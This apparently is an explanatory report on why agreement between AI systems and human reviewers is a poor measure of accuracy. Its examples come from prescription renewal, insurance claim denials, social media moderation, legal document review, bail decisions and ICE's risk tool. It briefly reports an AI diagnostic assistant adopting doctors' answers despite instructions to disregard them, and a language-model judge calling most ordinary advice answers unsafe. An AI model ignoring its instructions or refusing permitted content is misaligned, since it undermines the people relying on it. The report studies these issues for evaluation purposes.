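Even when the AI's recommendation is hidden, a doctor who works from information the AI collected can still repeat the AI's mistakes. Suppose a patient wants to renew a blood pressure drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. The AI asks about dizziness and swelling but not pregnancy, then writes a summary. A doctor who reads only the summary approves the renewal, as the AI did. They agree because both decisions rest on the same incomplete information, and the doctor has no sign that anything is missing.

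The doctors at Cedars-Sinai had some protection because they spoke to each patient and could notice if their account had changed since the chat. Files prepared by people can mislead a reviewer too. Debby Day, a former medical director at the US health insurer Cigna, noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient in a request for her newborn's epilepsy evaluation. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases*, report that Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial.

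Some evidence suggests that doctors don't simply copy what an AI has gathered. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before a specialist appointment. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who did not. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. But these specialists saw their patients and could ask their own questions, so the finding doesn't carry over to a doctor who approves requests from a queue of summaries.

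### Signing off without review

In extreme cases, the expert signs off on the system's answer without reviewing the case. The best-documented example is Cigna's use of PxDx, a simple matching program that compared each claim with a list of the tests Cigna would pay for with each diagnosis and flagged mismatches for denial on medical grounds. Internal records obtained by ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

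Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It also denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica that they had used PxDx to reject claims quickly. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members have since sued the company in California.

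If the former employees are right, PxDx and Cigna's doctors must have agreed close to 100% of the time, however good or bad the list was. The matches would have included the denial of a vitamin D test that an independent reviewer ruled medically necessary seven months after the patient had it. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so it would also have learned little about its errors by waiting for appeals.

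Speed targets encourage this kind of review. Day told Rucker and Armstrong that Cigna tracked her minutes and warned her to work faster. But people also follow machines when they have time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of mistaken reversals stayed at about 7% with and without time pressure, although the pressure made the errors larger. How a screen presents the options also matters. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five workers agreed on 38% of them, compared with 8% when unaided. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern about defaults in its letter on Utah's prescription pilot.

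### Testing whether reviewers are independent

The simplest safeguard is to have the expert decide from the original information and lock that decision before seeing the AI's output. The developer then calculates the agreement rate from the locked decisions. After seeing the output, the expert can still change the final decision for the patient's benefit, and these changes show how much the AI influences the expert. If the AI interviews patients, a doctor needs to interview a sample of them separately.

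The AI also has to work without seeing the expert's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked some doctors to enter their diagnoses before getting the AI's opinion, and gave others the AI's opinion first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had answered first. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the AI even though its instructions were to disregard them.

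When a developer can't have every expert decide before seeing the AI's answer, it can show reviewers the answer for a randomly chosen set of cases and hide it for the rest. The developer then compares how often reviewers agree with the AI in the two sets. If they agree on 80% of cases when the answer is hidden and 95% when it is shown, they have adopted the AI's answer in (0.95 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 75%, of the cases on which they would have disagreed. The lung pathology trial used a similar design, in which one group of pathologists began with the AI and the other without it.

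Planting errors in the AI's output tests reviewers more directly. In Dong and colleagues' study, 12 experts scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help, then saw the AI's scores and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had altered some of these scores by at least two points, and had told the experts that the AI could be wrong but not that some errors were deliberate. On a five-point scale, the experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the AI's correct scores. They clearly rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They rejected 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

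The experts' later revisions to their own scores were much less informative. They changed their scores in 21% of the 312 ratings on planted errors and 17% of the 960 on correct output. An expert who spots a planted error should often leave their own score alone, so a low revision rate is not in itself a failure. But someone who saw only the revisions could hardly have told when the AI was wrong. Evaluators should therefore both ask reviewers what they think of each output and record the final decision.

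Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors get past review. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors and 12 real ones in the same period, there were probably about 30 real errors, of which about 18 got through. The estimate holds only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. In live use, someone must make sure a planted error never reaches a patient.

Review times are the easiest thing to check, since most software already records them. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case cannot have read the file. A longer review is less conclusive, because a person can spend time on a case and still defer to the machine. Workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study took an average of 54 seconds per quote unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They still adopted most of the suggestions.

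### Assisted review as the intended use

Developers can reasonably argue that a tool that only gives advice should be tested with its output visible, because doctors will see it in practice. In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. A hospital choosing such a tool should want to know how good doctors' decisions are with it. It still needs to compare those decisions with correct answers, because a doctor who adopts the tool's mistake raises agreement just as much as one who adopts its correct answer.

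The argument fails for a system that will act alone, because the doctor who shaped the test results will no longer be there. The regulator needs to know what the AI does by itself. An independent test may well help the developer's case. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, more often than the doctors were with or without its help.

A developer might also argue that removing reviewers who rarely overrule the AI changes little. In the example of the 1,000 renewal requests, the system lets 16 hazard cases through with a reviewer and 20 without one. The difference is small because the reviewer gave patients little protection, catching only four of the 20. A regulator who took the reviewer's labels as correct would have expected only those four dangerous renewals from the AI on its own, one-fifth of the true number.

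## Content moderation: agreement on posts the system flagged

Social media platforms use software to find posts that break their rules, and they check its work mostly by reviewing the posts it removed. If the software leaves up a post that breaks the rules (a hazard case) and nobody reports it, a reviewer may never see it. So a platform can publish a high agreement rate without knowing how many violations its system missed.

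### How a post reaches a reviewer

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, describes how Facebook moderates posts. Matching software removes copies of material the company has already found to break its rules. For new material, a classifier, a model trained on reviewers' past decisions, estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule. It can then remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a reviewer. Posts that could cause serious harm or are spreading fast go to the front of the review queue. People whose posts Facebook removes can appeal, as can people who reported a post that stayed up.

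In those six months, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items in the EU, 81% of them automatically.

Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions. Before launching a new system, it runs the system without letting it act and has reviewers assess what it would have done. After the launch, engineers track how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. Meta also audits random samples of decisions, but the accuracy figure it published for this period covers only posts its software had acted on.

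When a platform checks only the posts its system removed, the system's own decisions determine which cases the platform tests. This is like testing a prescription AI by reviewing only the requests it held, not those it renewed.

### A million posts

Suppose people publish 1,000,000 posts, and 1,000 of them break the rules. The system removes 500 posts, of which 450 are true violations.

| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
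|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Left up | 550 | 998,950 | 999,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers who judge every removal correctly agree with the system 90% of the time. This figure is the system's precision, the share of its removals that were right. But the system missed 550 of the 1,000 violations, so its recall is only 45%. The reviewers would still agree 90% of the time however many violations it missed, because they never see those posts. The system's accuracy over all million posts is 99.94%, but a system that removed nothing would score 99.9%.

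The platform can raise its precision by removing fewer posts. If it removed only the 200 posts it was most confident about, and 196 of them broke the rules, its precision would rise to 98%, but 80% of violations would stay up.

Appeals reveal only some of the wrongful removals. Suppose 10 of the 50 people whose posts the system wrongly removed appeal, and the platform reverses eight of those decisions. Dividing reversals by removals gives an apparent error rate of 8 / 500, or 1.6%, when the true rate is 10%. As long as the platform never reverses a correct removal:

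apparent error rate = true error rate × share of wrongful removals appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

In the example, that is 10% × 20% × 80%, or 1.6%. The platform can lower this figure by making fewer mistakes, but also by making appeals harder to file or rejecting more of them.

### What reversals reveal

Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about its removals of unpaid content in the first half of 2025 and restored 786,034 items. That is about 35% of the removals that people appealed, but only 3.3% of all removals. Both percentages are rough, since some complaints concerned earlier removals. The true error rate is probably between the two, because people are more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong, but many people with a good case never appeal.

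The gap is widest for cybersecurity removals. People appealed only 2.6% of these, but Facebook reversed 94% of the removals they appealed. For bullying and harassment, people appealed 23% of removals and Facebook reversed 17% of those. Facebook therefore reversed 2.5% of all cybersecurity removals and 4% of all bullying and harassment removals, so by this measure the cybersecurity decisions look more accurate. The appealed cybersecurity removals may not be typical of the rest, but Meta could find out only by checking a sample of the removals nobody appealed.

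A change in reversals can still be a useful warning. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals increased. Davy cautions that the error rate can't be calculated from these numbers because some groups appeal more readily than others. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended publishing reversal rates, but not as the only measure of accuracy.

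Across all platforms, users have appealed 165 million decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The law also lets users take disputes to independent bodies, which overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, also accepts disputes about posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The independent bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes in those six months, presumably from people with unusually strong cases or unusual persistence, so the 52% rate can't be generalized to ordinary removals.

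Weatherbed, in *Instagram and Facebook are breaking the EU's illegal content rules*, reports that the Commission has also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram breach the DSA's rules on handling illegal content. The Commission objects, among other things, that users apparently can't add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. If so, Meta probably rejects some appeals that deserve to succeed, which makes an error rate based on reversals look lower.

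### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break these indicators down by official EU language.

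Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, objected that the law doesn't specify which posts to measure or whose labels to treat as correct. They also pointed out that literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when violations are rare.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addressed part of this problem with standard reporting templates, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. These platforms must now report accuracy, precision and recall separately, describe how they calculated them, and publish a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views.

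However, under the instructions, platforms report recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this recall would always be 100%, because a removed post can't be a missed violation. A platform has to look for missed violations among the posts the software didn't remove, and the instructions don't set a common method for finding them. Suppose that, in the example of the million posts, users and reviewers find 30 of the 550 violations the software missed. If the platform counts only the violations it knows about, recall is 450 / 480, or 94%. If it estimates the total number of violations from a random sample, recall is about 45%.

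### What the platforms reported

The first reports on the new templates were due at the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said that the public could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Comparing their accuracy is much harder. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that the eight largest platforms had reported about themselves, including these:

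| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures resemble those in the example. Its accuracy rounds to 100%, but the software missed nearly half of the violations. If YouTube's three figures come from a single sample, about 1.1% of the posts in it broke the rules, and the software caught roughly one in 670 of those. A system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. YouTube's recall may be so low because of how Google counted violations, since Google reported a recall of 99.96% for ads.

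TikTok has the lowest accuracy in the table and by far the highest recall, but its recall figure probably measures something else. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok said its software acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate. The recall figure is therefore probably the share of known violations that software handled alone, which excludes violations nobody found. TikTok's accuracy figure supports this reading. With 97.6% precision and 93.8% recall, accuracy would be about 91.7% if TikTok counted none of the posts it had correctly left up, and close to 100% if it counted all of them.

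Six months earlier, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), announcing its previous report, gave an "accuracy rate of 99.2%" without defining it. The drop to 91.8% in the later report probably reflects a change in how TikTok calculated the rate more than worse moderation. TikTok also counted comments for the first time in that report.

Meta has changed its measure too. For the first half of 2025, it reported an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals and other actions that it later reversed. It warned that not all reversals are errors and that it doesn't reverse all errors. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For unpaid content on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 18.5% in German. Every language was above the combined rate, apparently because that rate covers much more than posts in an identified language. For example,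 Facebook automatically closed 105 million accounts, more than five times the number of posts it automatically removed. If most of those accounts were obvious fakes, including them would have pulled the combined rate below the rate for people who were posting normally.

Later that year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced "enforcement precision", the share of all removals worldwide that were correct. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so up to 13% of Instagram's removals were wrong. Trujillo and colleagues list a precision of 97% for Instagram in the second half of 2025, which implies an error rate of 3%. Both figures may be right, since the 97% covers automated moderation in the EU, but they give users very different error rates for overlapping periods. Meta also wrote that it had wrongly removed less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content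 posted. Mistakes seem far rarer by this measure because it divides them by all posts instead of by removals.

Trujillo and colleagues criticise several platforms for not following the templates. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead of language, and X covered only seven of the 24 official languages. Snapchat's overall figures are also inconsistent. It reported 94% precision and 95% recall, which would mean at least 89% accuracy if all three figures described the same decisions, but it reported 84% accuracy.

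Davy calls the accuracy information published under Article 15 so far "essentially meaningless" and argues that platforms already calculate better measures for their own use. That criticism is partly out of date, because the templates now include precision and recall, and Meta publishes its precision. But outsiders still can't check the figures. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long treated such reports as public relations, and sees the independent audits required by Article 37 of the DSA as an important remedy. To verify a recall figure, an auditor would need to see how the platform looked for violations its software had missed.

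### Language models as moderators

Platforms have begun to use large language models for this work. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) mentions a pilot, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook. These models can apply a written policy without first learning from thousands of labelled posts. Developers often evaluate them by how often they agree with human labels, but in the studies of AI judges described earlier, some judges with high agreement missed most or all of the rare violations.

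Agreement also depends on the type of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge chatbot answers to two groups of prompts. One group concerned violence, crime and similar subjects, and the other asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The researchers also translated the material from English into five languages and checked whether each model's verdict changed.

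Command-A, one of the six models, gave matching verdicts across languages on the safety of the advice answers 98.7% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to Cohen's kappa, was only 0.09 because the model called nearly every answer safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower matching rate on the violence prompts, 94.7%, but an alpha of 0.80. GPT-4o mini's verdicts on the advice answers matched 100% of the time, and alpha couldn't be calculated because the model gave every answer the same label.

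The models differed most on the less obvious harms. When they judged the prompts themselves, none of the six rated more than 8% of the violence prompts as safe, but the share of advice prompts rated safe ranged from 13% to 81%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models identified toxic content inconsistently across languages and dialects. A platform that reports one agreement rate for all its languages could therefore be hiding poor moderation in some of them.

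This study is limited as evidence about moderation because the models judged chatbot answers, not social media posts, and Google Translate may have changed the meaning of some texts. The researchers also compared the models with themselves and one another, not with human policy labels, so the results show that the models were inconsistent but not which verdicts were right.

Language models can also affect the measurement itself. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was using AI to help measure how much violating content people see, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, the share of Facebook views that contained violating nudity had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta plausibly attributes the fall to better enforcement. But if similar models remove posts and label the sample used for measurement, they may miss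 the same violations, and the measured share would fall even if users saw just as much nudity.

### Policy, reviewers and users

A reviewer's label can differ from both the written policy and what users think the platform should allow. Suppose someone writes to a friend, "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends", and the software removes the post as a threat. A hurried reviewer upholds the removal because the policy bans threats to kill. The platform then counts the removal as correct, even though the people who wrote the policy meant real threats and the two friends see only a joke.

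Measured violation rates can shift considerably when reviewers change how they read a rule. On Instagram, the estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking nudity rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently without any change in what people were posting. Meta attributes the rise to improvements in reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how they labelled the sample.

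Language models can also differ over what a rule means. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the advice answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other models mostly accepted them. More labels from either side wouldn't settle this disagreement, because someone has to decide what the policy is.

Facebook argued in 2019 that ambiguous cases would complicate the kind of measures its experts had recommended. It had a point, but it could publish how often reviewers disagree and send the disputed cases to the people who wrote the policy.

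Even perfect agreement with the policy doesn't show that the policy protects users. A Danish report, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, cites a 2026 study by Digitalt Ansvar that found the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025, after Meta changed its policies and approach. If a platform stops banning a type of post, those posts no longer count as violations, so its recall can rise while users see more of them.

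### Sampling all posts

A platform can estimate how many violations its system misses by having reviewers label a random sample of all posts, including those that the system didn't flag and nobody reported. Mixing the unflagged posts with removed ones, without telling reviewers which are which, also keeps the system's decisions from influencing their labels.

Complaints about posts left up are a poor substitute. Meta received 1.94 million such complaints about unpaid content on Facebook in the first half of 2025 and then removed 190,252 items. Meta would otherwise have missed those violations, but someone had to see each post, report it and then challenge Facebook's refusal to act. Members of a private group who all approve of a violating post are unlikely to report it.

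The main drawback of random sampling is that reviewers spend most of their time on harmless posts. In the example, 550 of the 999,500 posts left up are violations, or about one in 1,800. A random sample of 10,000 of them would contain five or six. If reviewers found five, the best estimate would be 500 missed violations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 160 to 1,170. Recall could then be anywhere from 28% to 74%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the 94% figure was wrong.

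At 30 seconds per post, labelling that sample would take about 83 hours. On a larger platform with the same rates, estimating the number of missed violations to within about 10% would require labelling around 700,000 posts, or three years of work for one person. Meta says about 40,000 people work on safety and security, so it could easily afford one overall estimate. Separate estimates for each of a dozen or more types of violation in 24 languages would cost hundreds of times as much, and a small platform might struggle to pay for even one estimate.

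Platforms can reduce the cost of review by sampling more heavily from posts that the classifier scored as somewhat suspicious, then weighting the results to represent all posts. Suppose 20,000 of the posts left up had such scores and contained 400 of the 550 missed violations. A sample of 5,000 of them would include about 100 violations, enough for a fairly precise estimate. The other 150 violations would be among the 979,500 posts that the classifier scored as harmless, and a sample of 5,000 of those would probably contain one or none. If reviewers found none, there could still be nearly 600 violations in that group. Counting the violations that the classifier scored as harmless therefore still requires reviewing many more posts.

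## Legal AI: document review, bail and detention decisions

In American lawsuits, each side must give the other the documents that bear on the dispute, which in a large case can mean sorting through more than a million files. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those labels to rank or classify the rest. Courts have ordered parties to check for relevant documents that the software missed. Online platforms, by contrast, seldom explain how they look for violations that their software left up.

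### From agreement to recall

Human reviewers, the obvious benchmark for document review software, often disagree with one another. In 2010, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot compared lawyers' review of documents for a US Justice Department inquiry with fresh reviews by two other teams. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports the overlap between reviews, which is the number of documents both marked relevant divided by the number at least one marked relevant. The overlap with the original review was 0.163 for one team and 0.158 for the other, or about one document in six. Even when the same person, a state archivist, judged the same records twice, the overlap was between 0.60 and 0.81.

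In 2011, Grossman and Cormack argued that technology-assisted review could be more effective than having people read everything. Their evidence came from a 2009 exercise with 569,034 emails, of which typically 0.6% were relevant to a given topic. They reported recall and precision instead of an agreement rate, which would have been high even for software that selected nothing. The software-assisted reviews ranged from finding 69% of the relevant emails with 88% precision to finding 87% with 67% precision.

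Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant, and the software selects 800, of which 600 are relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Discarded | 400 | 98,800 | 99,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The software agrees with a perfect reviewer on 99.4% of the documents, but its recall is only 60%. To look for the 400 relevant documents it missed, lawyers use an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of what the software discarded. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, here 400 / 99,200, or about 0.4%.

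An elusion of 0.4% sounds reassuring for the same reason that 99.4% agreement does: relevant documents are rare. Software that discarded everything would have an elusion of only 1%. The figure becomes useful when someone converts it into recall:

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion × documents discarded)

The estimate also needs a large sample. If reviewers read 2,000 discarded documents and found eight relevant ones, the best estimate would be about 400 missed documents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 170 to 780. Recall could be from 43% to 78%.

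### A court-ordered test

The 2018 order on search methods in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, is a well-known example of such a check. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* reports that Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert issued it with Maura Grossman, the court-appointed special master. Mondaq's *Orders Reveal New Method of Validating TAR Technology Assisted Review Search Results* explains that parties had to show that the number of documents they had wrongly classified as irrelevant was acceptably low.

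A party that used software to narrow down what its reviewers read had to draw three samples: 500 documents the reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 the software had excluded. An expert on the case then labelled all 3,000 without knowing which sample a document came from or how anyone had labelled it before. The order treated an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the final judgement also depended on how many documents the review had missed and what was in them.

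This protocol avoids several of the faults described in earlier sections. The expert can't defer to the software, the sample includes documents that the software rejected, and a missed document counts for more if it matters to the case. A party that relied only on human reviewers had to pass a similar test.

An elusion test can also lead to more work. In the litigation over 3M's military earplugs, the parties ran one and then could not agree on the number of relevant documents. *Pretrial Order No. 44* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2020) adopted a plan for further software-assisted review of the unread documents.

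Lawyers probably started measuring recall earlier than doctors or platforms because opposing lawyers could insist on it. A missed email may prove the other side's case, and the other side's lawyers can demand a search for it. But a patient whose prescription an AI wrongly renewed usually doesn't know that anything went wrong.

### Language models as document reviewers

In 2026, Keeling and colleagues published a comparison for the law firm Redgrave of two document review methods, using 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. One method was aiR, a language model tool from the software company Relativity. In the other, junior lawyers read documents in the order that Relativity's older machine-learning software suggested and made the final decision on relevance. A senior expert independently labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The counts and agreement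 rates below follow from the recall and precision that Cormack and Grossman report.

| | Marked relevant | Correctly marked, out of 73 | Recall | Precision | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 92.7% |
| Older software and junior lawyers | 120 | 47 | 64% | 39% | 90.1% |
| aiR | 224 | 64 | 88% | 29% | 83.1% |

Ranking the three options by agreement reverses their order by recall, so a law firm that chose by agreement would pick the one that finds no relevant documents.

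Cormack and Grossman, who received the data from Redgrave, object that the headline comparison of aiR's 88% recall with the older software's 64% is unfair, because junior lawyers could reject documents the older software had found, but nobody filtered aiR's selections. Without filtering, the older software reached 97% recall and aiR 88%, although the older software's selection would probably have cost too much to review. When junior lawyers filtered both, recall was 64% for the older software and 59.5% for aiR. The junior lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no software could have done much better after their filtering.

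The expert's labels are also one person's opinion. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers had marked relevant, and aiR may have done better than they did partly because the person who wrote its instructions interpreted the request more as the expert did. The study covers one heavily publicised dispute, so it is weak evidence about language models in other cases.

Cormack and Grossman also tested their own method, S-CAL, which learned from 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. Its overlap with the expert was 0.361, slightly higher than the junior lawyers' 0.322. This may be because software can average out the individual mistakes of the people it learns from, as in the earlier example of an AI trained on many doctors, but a gap this small could be due to chance. They conclude that S-CAL is about as effective as aiR and runs quickly and cheaply on ordinary hardware,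 though they are judging a method they designed. They could not compare its cost with aiR's because Relativity declined to give them enough pricing detail.

### Bail and the selective labels problem

A lawyer can always check a decision to discard a document by reading it, but a decision to detain a defendant can't be checked this way. When a US judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, one of the main questions is whether the person will return to court. The court learns the answer only if the judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it also arises in many other fields where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

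Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 91 of them fail to appear. An algorithm would also release 700, but it would detain 50 of the people the judge released and release 50 of those the judge detained, so it agrees with the judge in 90% of cases.

The judge released 50 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and court records show that 26 of them failed to appear. The judge detained another 50 whom the algorithm would have released, so the records can't show how many of them would have failed to appear. The algorithm's choices lead to fewer missed court dates than the judge's if that number is below 26 and more if it is above 26, but the agreement rate is 90% either way.

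Matching the judge is also a poor training target. An algorithm that always agreed with this judge would produce the same 91 failures to appear and detain the same 300 people, including any who would have come to court.

### Learning from lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way around part of the problem by using the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a more lenient colleague in the same courthouse hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 fail to appear. Researchers can then test the algorithm as follows:

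1. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk.
2. The researchers remove the 200 with the highest risk, as if the algorithm had detained them. This leaves 700, the number that the stricter judge released.
3. They count how many of those 700 failed to appear, and compare the count with the stricter judge's 91.

If the answer is 63, the algorithm would have prevented 28 failures without detaining more people than the stricter judge did. Every outcome in the calculation was observed, because the lenient judge released all the defendants it includes.

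Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without increasing detention, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Both estimates also depend on filling in detained defendants' missing outcomes from those of similar defendants whom judges released. The researchers checked the estimates by comparing lenient and strict judges.

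The method assumes that the judges hear comparable cases, which is plausible where a court assigns cases roughly at random. It also requires judges who release nearly everyone. The lenient judge's decisions improve the algorithm's result somewhat, because the calculation excludes the 100 defendants that judge detained. If the judge chose them based on something seen in court but missing from the records, the algorithm would do worse on its own.

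*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) raises the further problem that some defendants may be ineligible for bail. Even lenient judges never release them, so there are no outcomes from which to estimate their risk. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) states that all methods of filling in missing outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

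The most common objection is that judges know things that are not in the data. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates may be badly biased if they ignore this information. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) addresses this problem by calculating a range of possible results instead of a single estimate.

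The example of the 1,000 defendants shows how such a range can settle a question. Suppose that released defendants with records like those of the 50 disputed detainees fail to appear 20% of the time. If the judge's private information was worthless, about ten of the 50 would fail to appear. If it helped the judge pick out detainees who were twice as risky as their records suggest, 20 would, which is still below 26. The judge's choices were better only if the detainees were more than 2.6 times as risky as their records suggest. People who know the court can debate whether that is plausible.

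Even a correct estimate covers only the outcome that the researchers chose, such as court attendance. Many US judges also consider whether a defendant might commit a new crime, and detention harms the person detained. An algorithm that does better than judges on court attendance could do worse on preventing new crimes or limiting the harm of detention.

### How an immigration agency raised agreement

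An agency can also raise agreement by changing its software to fit what its staff already do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did this with its Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends whether to detain or release people ICE has arrested. The tool scores each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then looks up the combination of the two scores in a table. For some combinations, it makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to a supervisor. Supervisors can also override a recommendation if they explain why.

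*U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, covers 228,095 decisions from July 2012 to the end of 2013. ICE staff overrode the tool in 21.9% of them. In another 18.4%, the tool had made no recommendation. If staff overrode only actual recommendations, they rejected about 27% of the recommendations the tool made.

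ICE changed the RCA's scoring in January 2014. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) quotes the memo that announced the changes. In it, ICE said the changes would strengthen the tool's alignment with its priorities and with "actual Detain/Release decisions", and that it intended a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". One of ICE's stated reasons for the changes was therefore that its staff disagreed with the tool.

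Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, describe the new rules, which they obtained through public records requests and a lawsuit. The edits included the following:

- The threshold for high public safety risk fell from 12 points to 9, and the maximum score for low risk fell from 4 to 3.
- Drug possession, except for marijuana, and domestic violence moved from low to moderate severity, while petty larceny and illegal re-entry moved from moderate to low.
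- Community ties, such as living with close family, counted for more in a person's favour.
- People with a high safety risk and a medium or high flight risk no longer received a recommendation that they could leave on bond.
- For people with a low safety risk but a high flight risk, the tool stopped recommending detention with the option of bond and left the decision to a supervisor.

The last change removes a possible override without improving any recommendation, because a supervisor has nothing to overrule when the tool makes no recommendation. Some of the edits were more lenient, and more people with strong community ties and no criminal record were now recommended for release. But Evans and Koulish had also asked ICE for the data behind the risk factors and their weights, and they received no document showing where the scoring came from.

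ICE's agreement with its risk assessment tool's recommendations rose from 78% to 92%, with an override rate of 7.6% from January to August 2014. ICE cited the fall in overrides when the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (OIG) recommended that it measure the tool's accuracy and effectiveness. The OIG replied that ICE's measures checked whether officers completed the assessment and whether its recommendations "match the decisions officers would already make". ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool had recommended their release, and it had no evidence that the tool had become better at judging risk.

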